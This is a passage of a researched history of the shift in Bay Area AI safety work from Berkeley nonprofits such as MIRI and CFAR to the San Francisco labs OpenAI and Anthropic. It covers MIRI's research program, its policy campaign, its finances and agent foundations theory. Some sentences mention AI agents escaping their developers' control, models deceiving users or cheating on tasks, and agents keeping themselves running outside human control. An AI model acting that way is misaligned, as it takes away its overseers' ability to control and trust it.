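# The Shift of the Bay Area AI Safety Scene from Berkeley Nonprofits to San Francisco Labs

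## Berkeley nonprofits and San Francisco labs before 2020

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and the San Francisco Bay Area has long had one of the largest concentrations of people in the field. In the 2010s, they gathered around a few small nonprofits in Berkeley, a university city on the eastern side of the bay. In the 2020s, much of the staff, money and prestige went to research teams at two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The cities are less than an hour apart by train, but the employers operate under different constraints. A nonprofit depends on donations and can study whatever its donors will fund, while a company has to sell products and keep up with competitors.

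### MIRI, LessWrong and CFAR

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the Berkeley nonprofits, originally set out to build the kind of AI it later warned against. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky concluded that a machine far more intelligent than people would not necessarily share human morality. By 2013, when the institute took its present name, its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Building such a system was now the last of its listed aims, to be done "as necessary".

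Researchers now call the underlying problem alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend. MIRI's approach was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. For example, *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and collaborators at MIRI, concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Any machine with finite computing power will often be in this position. Work like this needs mathematicians but very little computing power. MIRI continued it for the rest of the decade, and later gave up most of its technical research in favor of public campaigning.

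In February 2009, Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a community blog about clear reasoning and AI. The people who gathered around it became known as the rationalist community. The site also helped MIRI recruit people for its Visiting Fellows Program, which brought participants in for several weeks of joint research. Many of them had first come across the institute on LessWrong.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of Yudkowsky's frustration that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to work on the problem. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the nonprofit was incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took the name CFAR a year later. It taught reasoning techniques at workshops of around 32 people each, and by July 2017 it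 had 909 alumni. For its first years CFAR presented itself as teaching thinking skills for any purpose, but in December 2016 Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety.

### How the nonprofits came to Berkeley

MIRI began in the Atlanta area and moved to California in February 2005. *The SF Bay Area*, a wiki article by Ruby last updated in 2020, quotes the institute's notice, which gave the reasons as staying "in better contact with donors" and finding team members and collaborators. Timelines Wiki says the institute wanted to be at the heart of the technology industry, but the institute's own notice is the better guide to its motives. Donors did come forward after the move. Within a year, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel was backing a fundraiser that matched gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined its board of advisors.

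That first move was to Silicon Valley, at the southern end of the bay, where the Visiting Fellows Program ran from a house in Santa Clara. Around the start of 2011, a would-be visitor who had read that the house was moving to Berkeley asked on LessWrong, in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, whether it still existed. The answer was that the program had temporary quarters until it found something more permanent. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported that the institute had been renting a Berkeley office that "bustles with activity every day". At the end of June that year, MIRI took over a floor in downtown Berkeley with CFAR, which it called its "child organization".

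MIRI had come west in 2005 for donors, but it chose its new office to be near mathematicians. MIRI (2013) noted that the office was two blocks from the University of California campus, and that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic, the subject closest to MIRI's research. It hoped to get to know the professors and students. Six months earlier, MIRI had sold the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, to Singularity University. It said in Singularity University's announcement of the sale that the money would help it hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

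Organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, also came to the Bay Area. GiveWell, a charity evaluator from New York, completed its move to San Francisco in February 2013. The movement held its first international summit that year in an Oakland group house, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, decided in 2016 to move to the Bay Area from Britain and went back in 2019.

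People followed the organizations. CFAR's 2017 impact report found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's "expected impact," a measure CFAR designed and used to evaluate its own work. A July 2017 notice, which Ruby reproduces, offered a three-bedroom house on Ward Street for $4,100 a month and described the street as "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley." Another passage in the same collection is a complaint that newcomers were promised community but found a small number of well-connected people whom everyone else was trying to see. In 2020 MIRI discussed leaving but decided to stay.

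### OpenAI, Anthropic and the lab safety team

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The two that matter most here both grew up in San Francisco, though one of them, OpenAI, began as a nonprofit. It introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a research organization "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs, and donors had committed $1 billion. According to an early copy of Wikipedia's article *OpenAI*, the founders were motivated partly by concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

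OpenAI's founding statement exists in two versions. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, quotes it as saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "possible". OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic two years after that. The founders included the siblings Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice president of safety and policy. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine more OpenAI employees who joined them, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* lists seven founders in total; the larger figure probably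 includes early staff. After its second funding round, the company had about 40 people in what it called a "plant-filled office" in San Francisco. Its early office space in the city covered less than 18,000 square feet. By April 2026, according to CoStar News' *How Anthropic is growing its office empire in downtown San Francisco* (2026), Anthropic held more than 900,000 square feet and OpenAI more than a million.

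A lab safety team is a group of researchers at a frontier lab who work to make its models safe or study their risks. In its launch announcement, for example, Anthropic (2021) said it wanted large AI systems that are steerable (they do what people direct them to do), interpretable (people can work out from the inside why a system produced an answer) and robust (they keep behaving well when the input is strange or hostile). It listed "Learning from Human Preferences" among its team's earlier projects. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

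This work requires large models to experiment on. Anthropic made the same point when it promised to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research". A Berkeley nonprofit could pay a logician, but it could not train a frontier model. Anyone who came to believe that alignment had to be worked out on such models therefore had a reason to join a company, apart from salary or the attractions of San Francisco.

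The companies also had ties to the nonprofits. Thiel, the early MIRI donor, was among OpenAI's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, matched donations to MIRI in the winter of 2010–11 and led Anthropic's first funding round a decade later. Dario Amodei took part in the phone call that opened a 2011 correspondence between Tallinn and GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky about MIRI's merits. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind, a British frontier lab that Google later bought, get started by introducing its founders to Thiel in 2010.

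### A change of city and a change of employer

"From Berkeley to San Francisco" therefore describes two changes at once. A person can start working in another city, and a person can leave a nonprofit for a company. Sorting the best-known organizations by both gives this:

| | Berkeley | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit** | MIRI; CFAR; Lightcone Infrastructure (runs LessWrong); Constellation (shared offices and programs for AI safety) | GiveWell; Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving; Center for AI Safety; OpenAI, 2015–2019 |
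| **Company** | No frontier lab | OpenAI, since 2019; Anthropic |

People confuse the move from nonprofits to labs with the move from Berkeley to San Francisco because Berkeley had no frontier lab. A researcher who left MIRI for OpenAI or Anthropic changed employer and city together, so nobody could tell from the résumé alone which change had mattered.

San Francisco had nonprofits as well as labs. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and a private foundation, Good Ventures, became the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits. It took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, and much of its early money in the field went to Berkeley groups. MIRI received $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. CFAR received just over $1 million in 2016 and another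 $1 million in 2018. So even at the height of the Berkeley period, a San Francisco funder made some of the most important decisions about which Berkeley groups would grow.

The Center for AI Safety, which does research and trains newcomers, is a smaller exception. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists it as a San Francisco charity with a 2024 budget of $7.2 million. An organization's address also may not show where its staff work. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports a typical daily headcount of 12 in its San Francisco office and 11 in Washington, with staff working remotely from around a dozen countries.

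Where people live complicates the geography further, since a safety researcher could take a job at Anthropic without moving out of Berkeley. In *PSA*, a LessWrong post from after the pandemic, a former resident tells a friend that little happens in San Francisco because the rationalist community is in Berkeley and Oakland, and a 45-minute train ride keeps people from coming to things. Some members with jobs elsewhere put up with "awful, awful commutes" to live near the community. One commenter partly disagrees, arguing that the big AI companies are in San Francisco and their employees know LessWrong well.

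The employer probably matters much more than the city for theoretical alignment research done outside the frontier labs and not tied to their current models. The same is probably true of public criticism of how AI companies behave, which requires people who are free to make it. Both kinds of work could suffer if most of the people able to do them worked for a lab.

### Staff, events and prestige

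Three things could have crossed the bay, and the evidence for them is of very uneven quality.

Staff are the easiest to follow because people announce their jobs. AI Watch, a public dataset of positions in AI safety, shows that one career can span many organizations. It links Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to nine, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The dataset is much better at showing who joined an organization than who left. Of its 7,982 positions, 5,819 have no end date, some because the person is still there and others because nobody filled it in. Its coverage also thins out after 2021.

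The *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) lists Thursday dinners and an irregular Sunday brunch in Berkeley, a weekly reading group at Berkeley's Lighthaven venue, a choir near North Oakland and one monthly meetup in San Francisco. This is decent evidence that the scene's social life stayed in the East Bay, though a public index leaves out private dinners and anything inside company offices.

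Prestige can be observed only indirectly, through where ambitious people apply and what others say when seeking money or paying a compliment. In January 2025, organizers pitching a new venue in Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) praised Berkeley's existing venues, then argued that San Francisco "is where the cutting edge of AI development actually happens". They had every reason to promote the city to a funder, but that they expected this argument to work is still some evidence of its prestige. A reader commenting on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) still counted MIRI among the "most prestigious alignment research orgs" while congratulating it on changing direction. Such remarks are weak evidence individually, but they count for more when they agree with where people went to work.

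### Ended, moved or rebuilt

Where particular people went matters less than what they could do as a group, such as run a workshop, pursue a line of theory for ten years, or criticize a company without asking permission. A group can lose such an ability when the people doing the work stop and nobody takes it up. A clear example from MIRI's early history is Flare, a programming language for AI that it launched in 2001 and canceled in 2003.

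A capacity can also move to another organization with little interruption, as the Singularity Summit did when MIRI sold it. Or it can lapse until other people rebuild it by setting up something that does the same job. Timelines Wiki suggests that the Summit's original concern with long-term risks eventually passed to events like EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series. If so, the sale transferred the conference business, but other people rebuilt its original function elsewhere.

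The capacity for a kind of research doesn't always move with the people who did it. If a theory team of five closes and all five take AI safety jobs at frontier labs, the number of people working in AI safety stays the same. Whether any of them still does theory depends on what the labs hired them to do.

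## MIRI: from technical research to public campaigning

MIRI gave up most of its alignment research but remained open, funded and based in Berkeley. In 2020 its leaders shifted their main effort away from its largest research program, and they spent about two years looking for a better one. In 2023 they began trying to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of AI smarter than people. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was at its largest.

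### The research begun in 2017

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014 and worked mainly on agent foundations for the next three years. Much of this work dealt with what its researchers called embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Textbook models instead place the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real machine is much smaller than the world around it, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that end up working against each other. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2018 Update* that solving such problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe AI, but he hoped it would clear up enough confusion for later developers to see what they were dealing with.

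In 2017 MIRI started a second research program alongside the first, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and the researcher Benya Fallenstein. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI. They start with a system that contains a huge number of adjustable numbers, measure how wrong its outputs are, nudge every number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The resulting system can be very capable, but its inner workings are hard to understand and nobody designed them.

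Soares used evolution to explain why this worried MIRI. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might likewise produce a powerful system whose goals differ from the ones its developers trained it for. MIRI wanted a different general-purpose method whose workings people could follow from the start. Soares didn't expect it to match existing methods in speed or cost, and said it would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon".

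Researchers in the program also looked for parts of thinking that a machine could carry out transparently, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. They also wanted to build software for testing deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet implemented on a computer. Staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer.

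An aim Soares called "deconfusion" connected all this to the older research. It meant learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At the age of 10, for instance, he could not make sense of adding eight to infinity, but by 20 he had learned the concepts mathematicians had worked out, and he could. He thought that "optimization", and "aiming" an AI at a task, were still understood only about as well as infinity had been in 1700.

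The new program also seemed easier to staff. Agent foundations needed a rare type of mathematician, whereas Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. MIRI aimed to hire 10 researchers in 2018 and 2019, but it told donors that it had a net gain of two by its late-2018 fundraiser. Lack of money probably didn't limit hiring, since MIRI's previous fundraiser had passed all three of its targets (MIRI, 2017).

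### Results kept private by default

MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* announced that new results would be private by default. Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details of the 2017 program for some time. Even his solution to an older problem from the agent foundations agenda would appear in a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

MIRI feared that insights into how intelligence works would help other people build dangerous AI sooner. A MIRI employee confirmed this in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, but denied that it was also why MIRI published so few lists of its outputs. MIRI was already cautious before it adopted the policy. Soares quoted CFAR's Anna Salamon, who sat on MIRI's board, as saying that MIRI had checked "paranoidly" that *Logical Induction* wasn't dangerous before releasing it, though the paper involved no practical engineering.

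The policy made the program very hard to judge from outside. Soares admitted that most people outside MIRI would probably regard the work as academic, and that the case for it rested mainly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Outsiders who doubted those arguments could not look at the results, and other researchers could not learn much from the program if it went wrong.

### "Largely failed"

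In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the project but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in the annual update (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main effort. He could not say whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

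Slow progress was part of the reason for giving up. Soares thought alignment researchers had to finish their work before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He argued that if a project was moving too slowly to meet that deadline, it was better to drop it and look for one with a real chance.

The decision split the staff who had worked on the program. Some left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed and tried to rescue the 2017 research, and a third group went on to different experiments. Many of them, Soares included, still had some hope for the theory.

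MIRI's leaders were disappointed with their own research program, and they remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals. They said that whatever they did next would probably not resemble the research that was popular elsewhere, which ruled out the obvious alternative of taking up the kind of work the labs were doing.

MIRI was running other research at the time, some of it public. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames were a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among your hypotheses. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. So Soares was describing the failure of one program, although it was the largest. MIRI did not close its agent foundations team until 2024.

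### The debate about leaving the Bay Area

By the time of that announcement, many of MIRI's researchers were no longer in Berkeley. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, MIRI had moved most of its operations to more rural areas, where some staff lived and worked together in quarantine groups. Many liked the arrangement. MIRI reported quicker feedback on ideas and more changes of direction, the biggest being the decision to move away from the 2017 program.

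MIRI had been thinking about leaving the Bay Area for several years because of the housing crisis, what it saw as other failures of government, and parts of the local culture. The wider rationalist community was having a similar argument. The summary *Location Discussion Takeaways* (November 2020) distinguished the community's question of whether it still needed a hub in Berkeley from MIRI's decision about where to put an institute.

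In May 2021 MIRI's communications lead, Rob Bensinger, announced in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* (2021) that MIRI was moving "with high probability". Staff had spent hundreds of hours on the search and narrowed it to 30 promising parts of the United States. Above all they wanted somewhere researchers could "think unusually clearly and well", ideally a small campus with room for more buildings. Their two favorites were Bellingham, Washington, a town of 90,000 between Seattle and Vancouver, and Peekskill, New York, which has 24,000 people and lies on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from Manhattan. Bensinger gave even odds that MIRI would choose one of these, or somewhere like them, over ordinary offices in a city such as Reno.

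Readers raised practical problems. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, warned that both towns were too far from major cities and that MIRI would lose recruits whose partners also needed jobs. One person with severe seasonal depression, who expected to join the move, estimated about a 40% chance of giving up within two years if MIRI went to the Seattle area. People who had lived outside New York said that an hour's trip to Grand Central meant two hours to anywhere you wanted to go.

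On 28 June MIRI called off the move. The case against its favorite towns had grown stronger, but the main reason was that, after the December update, MIRI did not know what kind of organization it would be in two or five years. It was unwilling to pay for a move based on a guess. It would stay in the Bay Area and rely less on having everyone at its Berkeley base. The failure of its research had therefore helped to keep MIRI where it was, and San Francisco played no part in the decision.

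### Policy before research

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI supported its existing research on a smaller scale, looked for better plans and debated with others in the field, but it did not find another research program to commit to. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in October 2023. Early in 2024, he set out a strategy that MIRI had adopted the previous year, with three objectives. The first was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The second was communications, mainly to support the first. The third was research, which Bourgon said would probably matter less to MIRI than the other two. In a companion post, MIRI (2024) said more bluntly that its communications goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development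 worldwide.

Bourgon's argument had two halves. The first was that alignment research was too slow. MIRI thought the field understood far less than it needed to, and that most researchers were either working on something else or assuming the hardest part away. It also thought time was short. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. (The mean was 14.6, but one person had answered 52.)

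Public opinion had also become easier to move. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

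All of this was good evidence that people would now listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would stop anything. Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" and argued only that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to work. As a fallback, he proposed an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if governments later decided they had to. Such preparation might be useful after a serious accident, even if politicians ignored it at first.

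One MIRI staff member added a dissenting note to the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term. The dissenter wanted more experimental work, as well as technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers inside the labs. Over the following one to three years, they expected to achieve more by influencing the labs than by hoping for regulation.

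Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, believed people should not try to solve alignment at all at humanity's "current level of cognitive ability". They thought people should first find ways to make themselves smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the resulting minds. Bourgon noted that MIRI's staff had different levels of hope about this. But its two best-known figures clearly wanted a halt to do more than give today's researchers a few extra years.

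### The book and the campaign

Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They present this as the default outcome and say that people can still prevent it by not building the machine.

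According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors drew millions of views. Some reviewers thought everyone should read it, while others dismissed it. MIRI did not expect to make money from the book, and by the end of the year, producing and promoting it had cost far more than any income it brought in.

Its political effect is harder to measure. MIRI said that several members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking, but politicians often say such things to authors. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held up a copy of the book in Congress.

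After organizing its whole year around the launch, MIRI's communications team spread its efforts more widely in 2026. It started AI StopWatch, which publishes AI news and commentary daily and covers jobs, robots and privacy in the hope that readers interested in those topics will also read its coverage of extinction. MIRI also reported that summer that it had published an op-ed in *The Hill* calling for a global halt, that Soares had taken part in a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and that the book was available in seven other languages. In the fall MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one on AI agents that might soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control.

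In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a short film intended for cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It lists what AI companies have "signed you up for" and supports each item with news reports and documents.

In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) liked the idea of a campaign but doubted that this one would convince anyone new. Its film, rcc wrote, did not define superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The film also appealed to feelings about human extinction, which nearly everyone already opposes, without explaining why superintelligence would cause it. Another reader thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard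 that AI might kill everyone. They disagreed about whether MIRI still has to make its argument to the public or can assume people already know it.

By then, the dissenting staff member's forecast from early 2024 looked fairly accurate. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who favors an international treaty, said the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and by the fall, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. MIRI may have contributed to this, but much else had happened in the meantime, including a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

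### Money and staff

MIRI's spending fell after the research program ended and recovered as the campaign grew. The table combines figures from several of its updates.

| Year | Spending | Reserves at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million (highest of 2019–2024) | |
| 2022 | $5.4 million (lowest of 2019–2024) | |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) |
| 2025 | $7.1 million (expected) | $10 million (expected, before new donations) |
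| 2026 | $8 million (median projection) | |

Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI reported receiving in 2020. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021, and a smaller research effort afterward, let MIRI go six years without a fundraiser. At the end of 2024, it still had about two years of reserves, helped by a good year in the stock market. MIRI did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign.

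In December 2025, MIRI tried to raise $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that had supported MIRI before. The total of $3.4 million was a little over half the target, but still the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. MIRI estimated that about 350 people gave. Of these, 195 were new donors, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money.

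Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. Together they gave about seven times as much as the small donors had, and MIRI's reserves were then roughly three times as large as before the fundraiser. The campaign had attracted new supporters, but MIRI still depended on a few rich people for its financial security, as it had in the research years.

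MIRI's updates are less exact about staff than about money. The team shrank after its 2020 peak, but in 2024 MIRI was hiring again and moved into a larger office. By late 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to add more.

### How much research is left

MIRI retreated from alignment research. By December 2025, it described itself as doing only "a small amount" of that work in-house. Its attempt to replace gradient descent had ended as a major project, and other groups could hardly have taken it over because MIRI had kept the details private.

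"Campaigning" describes the rest of MIRI less well. Its Technical Governance Team studies how limits on AI could be written, monitored and enforced. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips, so the team has asked whether governments could track those chips and whether the chips could produce tamper-proof records of their use. It published a draft treaty to coincide with the book and later developed it into a longer international agreement. Six of its papers went to a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Its researchers also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, and one of them spoke on verification to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board.

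This is real research, some of it quite technical, but it starts from a conclusion MIRI had already reached. In one paper the team compared four futures: light regulation much like today's, a US national project to build advanced AI, a standoff between countries threatening each other with sabotage, and a worldwide halt. The team found that only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A reader who rates the danger lower than MIRI does could accept most of the team's work on chips and treaties and still reject that ranking.

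For 2026, MIRI projected spending $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on running the organization and $2.3 million on research. Research, the smallest category, includes most of the governance work, so alignment must account for only part of it.

Research had not always been MIRI's main focus. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI described technical research as its focus from 2000 to about 2022, but Bourgon writes in a more detailed history that its primary aim from about 2006 to 2012 was to build communities concerned with clear thinking and existential risk. The focus on agent foundations began in 2013. By that account, research was MIRI's main work for less than a decade before MIRI began to scale it back. The campaign was partly a return to outreach, aimed at a far larger audience than the readers of LessWrong.

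### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI's leaders gave up on the 2017 program in 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. The alternatives they listed at the time were all forms of alignment research: housing a range of approaches, committing to a new one, or carrying over ideas from the old one. The public's new interest in AI therefore cannot explain why the research stopped, but it does help explain why MIRI chose a campaign when it finally settled on a plan in 2023.

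The failure of the research and short timelines are difficult to separate as reasons for MIRI's shift, because Soares combined them. He thought the work was too slow for the time left, and he might well have continued it if he had expected to have fifty years. The release of GPT-4 in 2023 made some of his colleagues even more pessimistic about how much time they had.

There is little sign of a third possible explanation, that the program failed because MIRI lost too many researchers to the labs. Some of its staff did join labs, but MIRI was well funded in 2020, its team was larger than ever, and the departures it reported that December resulted from its decision to change direction. Competition for engineers may have contributed to its slow hiring in 2018, but a program that could not show its results would have had trouble recruiting anyway.

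The labs probably affected MIRI more through their progress than through their job offers. Every advance they made with gradient descent left MIRI less time to develop a slower, more transparent alternative, which could prevent a disaster only if it was ready before someone built a dangerous system in the usual way.

Some people thought the change would do harm. One commenter on Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would have little political influence "but succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The commenter said that the readers applauding the new strategy probably had no political power but might have been useful in solving the actual problem.

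MIRI had already answered this in Bourgon's announcement, arguing that alignment research would probably not have time to succeed unless policy gave it more, so anyone who wanted the research to succeed should also want the campaign. MIRI said it would keep funding some research, and that it often directed researchers and engineers who did not fit its unusual niches to Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley.

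That is a reasonable defense of how MIRI spends its own money, but a less convincing answer about newcomers. Someone deciding on a career would also have heard from MIRI that most existing alignment research misses the point, and that its two best-known thinkers believed people weren't yet clever enough to attempt the problem. That probably put some people off, but not enough to shrink the field around MIRI, since several other research organizations in Berkeley grew during the same years.

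## MIRI's agent foundations team, closed in 2024 and re-formed at Resolution in 2026

The return of agent foundations research suggests that independent theory in the Bay Area has survived the growth of the labs. No product depended on this work, so it should have been among the first to go. MIRI's team spent about ten years on it before MIRI parted with the team in June 2024. By September 2026, five researchers, at least two of them from the old team, had a new agent foundations group at Resolution, a nonprofit with a base in Berkeley and far more money than MIRI spent in its research years.

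### Putting a price on unproved theorems

The team's best-known result, logical induction, addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory. The theory describes a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of what it knows, and so gives each provable statement a probability of 1 and each refutable one a probability of 0. Nobody knows the digit a trillion trillion places into pi, and a sensible person would give each of the ten possibilities a 10% chance. The theory doesn't explain why 10% is a good answer when only one of the digits is actually possible.

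Scott Garrabrant and his collaborators answered with an imaginary market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share, and that price is the probability it assigns to the statement. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, buy and sell at those prices while a separate process slowly produces proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

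This condition has many consequences. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for one remote position in pi after another. A trader could keep selling it those shares at a profit, since only about one in ten would pay out. To prevent this, the reasoner has to lower its price to about 10 cents. It must also come to believe many theorems before anyone proves them, because otherwise a trader who spotted the pattern first could profit from the delay. Garrabrant and his collaborators also proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later probabilities, which matters for a machine that will keep changing.

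They found an algorithm that meets the condition, but it is much too slow for practical use. Its prices are guaranteed to be good eventually, but there is no useful limit on how long that takes.

### Where an agent ends

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, do not take for granted what an agent can see and what it can do. They start with a table. Each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the world that results. (Formally, a frame consists of a set of agents, a set of environments and a function that assigns a possible world to every pair.) Here is a frame for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

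| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Always carry it** | rain, umbrella | dry, umbrella |
| **Never carry it** | rain, no umbrella | dry, no umbrella |
| **Carry it only in rain** | rain, umbrella | dry, no umbrella |
| **Carry it only when dry** | rain, no umbrella | dry, umbrella |

An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. The first two rows give the person in the table control of the umbrella. An agent observes a fact if the agent's behavior can depend on that fact. This means that for any two rows, there must be a row that matches the first wherever the fact holds and the second wherever it doesn't. The last two rows let the person observe the rain.

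It follows that no agent can both observe and control the same fact. If an agent could both observe and control whether it rains, the table would need a row for "make it rain if it is dry, and make it dry if it is raining", and no possible world could fill that row's cells. The proof is a few lines long and derives the difference between observing and controlling from the table alone. A researcher can then redraw the agent's boundary, treating a whole team or part of a machine as one agent, and work out what that agent can observe and control.

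### Why a lab had little use for it

A lab safety team with a model due out in a few months has to find out whether the model deceives users or cheats on tasks, and how to prevent this. Logical induction and Cartesian frames give such a team nothing to measure, because they concern idealized agents. Any benefit would come years later, as clearer ideas about what it means for a machine to trust its successor or to have a boundary.

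Jeremy Gillen argued for doing the work anyway in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have not yet seen and design for them, but AI developers cannot. Gillen thinks they will need to, because a superintelligence will learn extensively, change itself and deal with other agents. A lab could accept all of this and still have better uses for its researchers next quarter. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford five theorists, but the theorists would not help much with either company's current models.

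That may explain why the labs did not build a team like MIRI's, but not why MIRI, which had no products, closed its own.

### The parting

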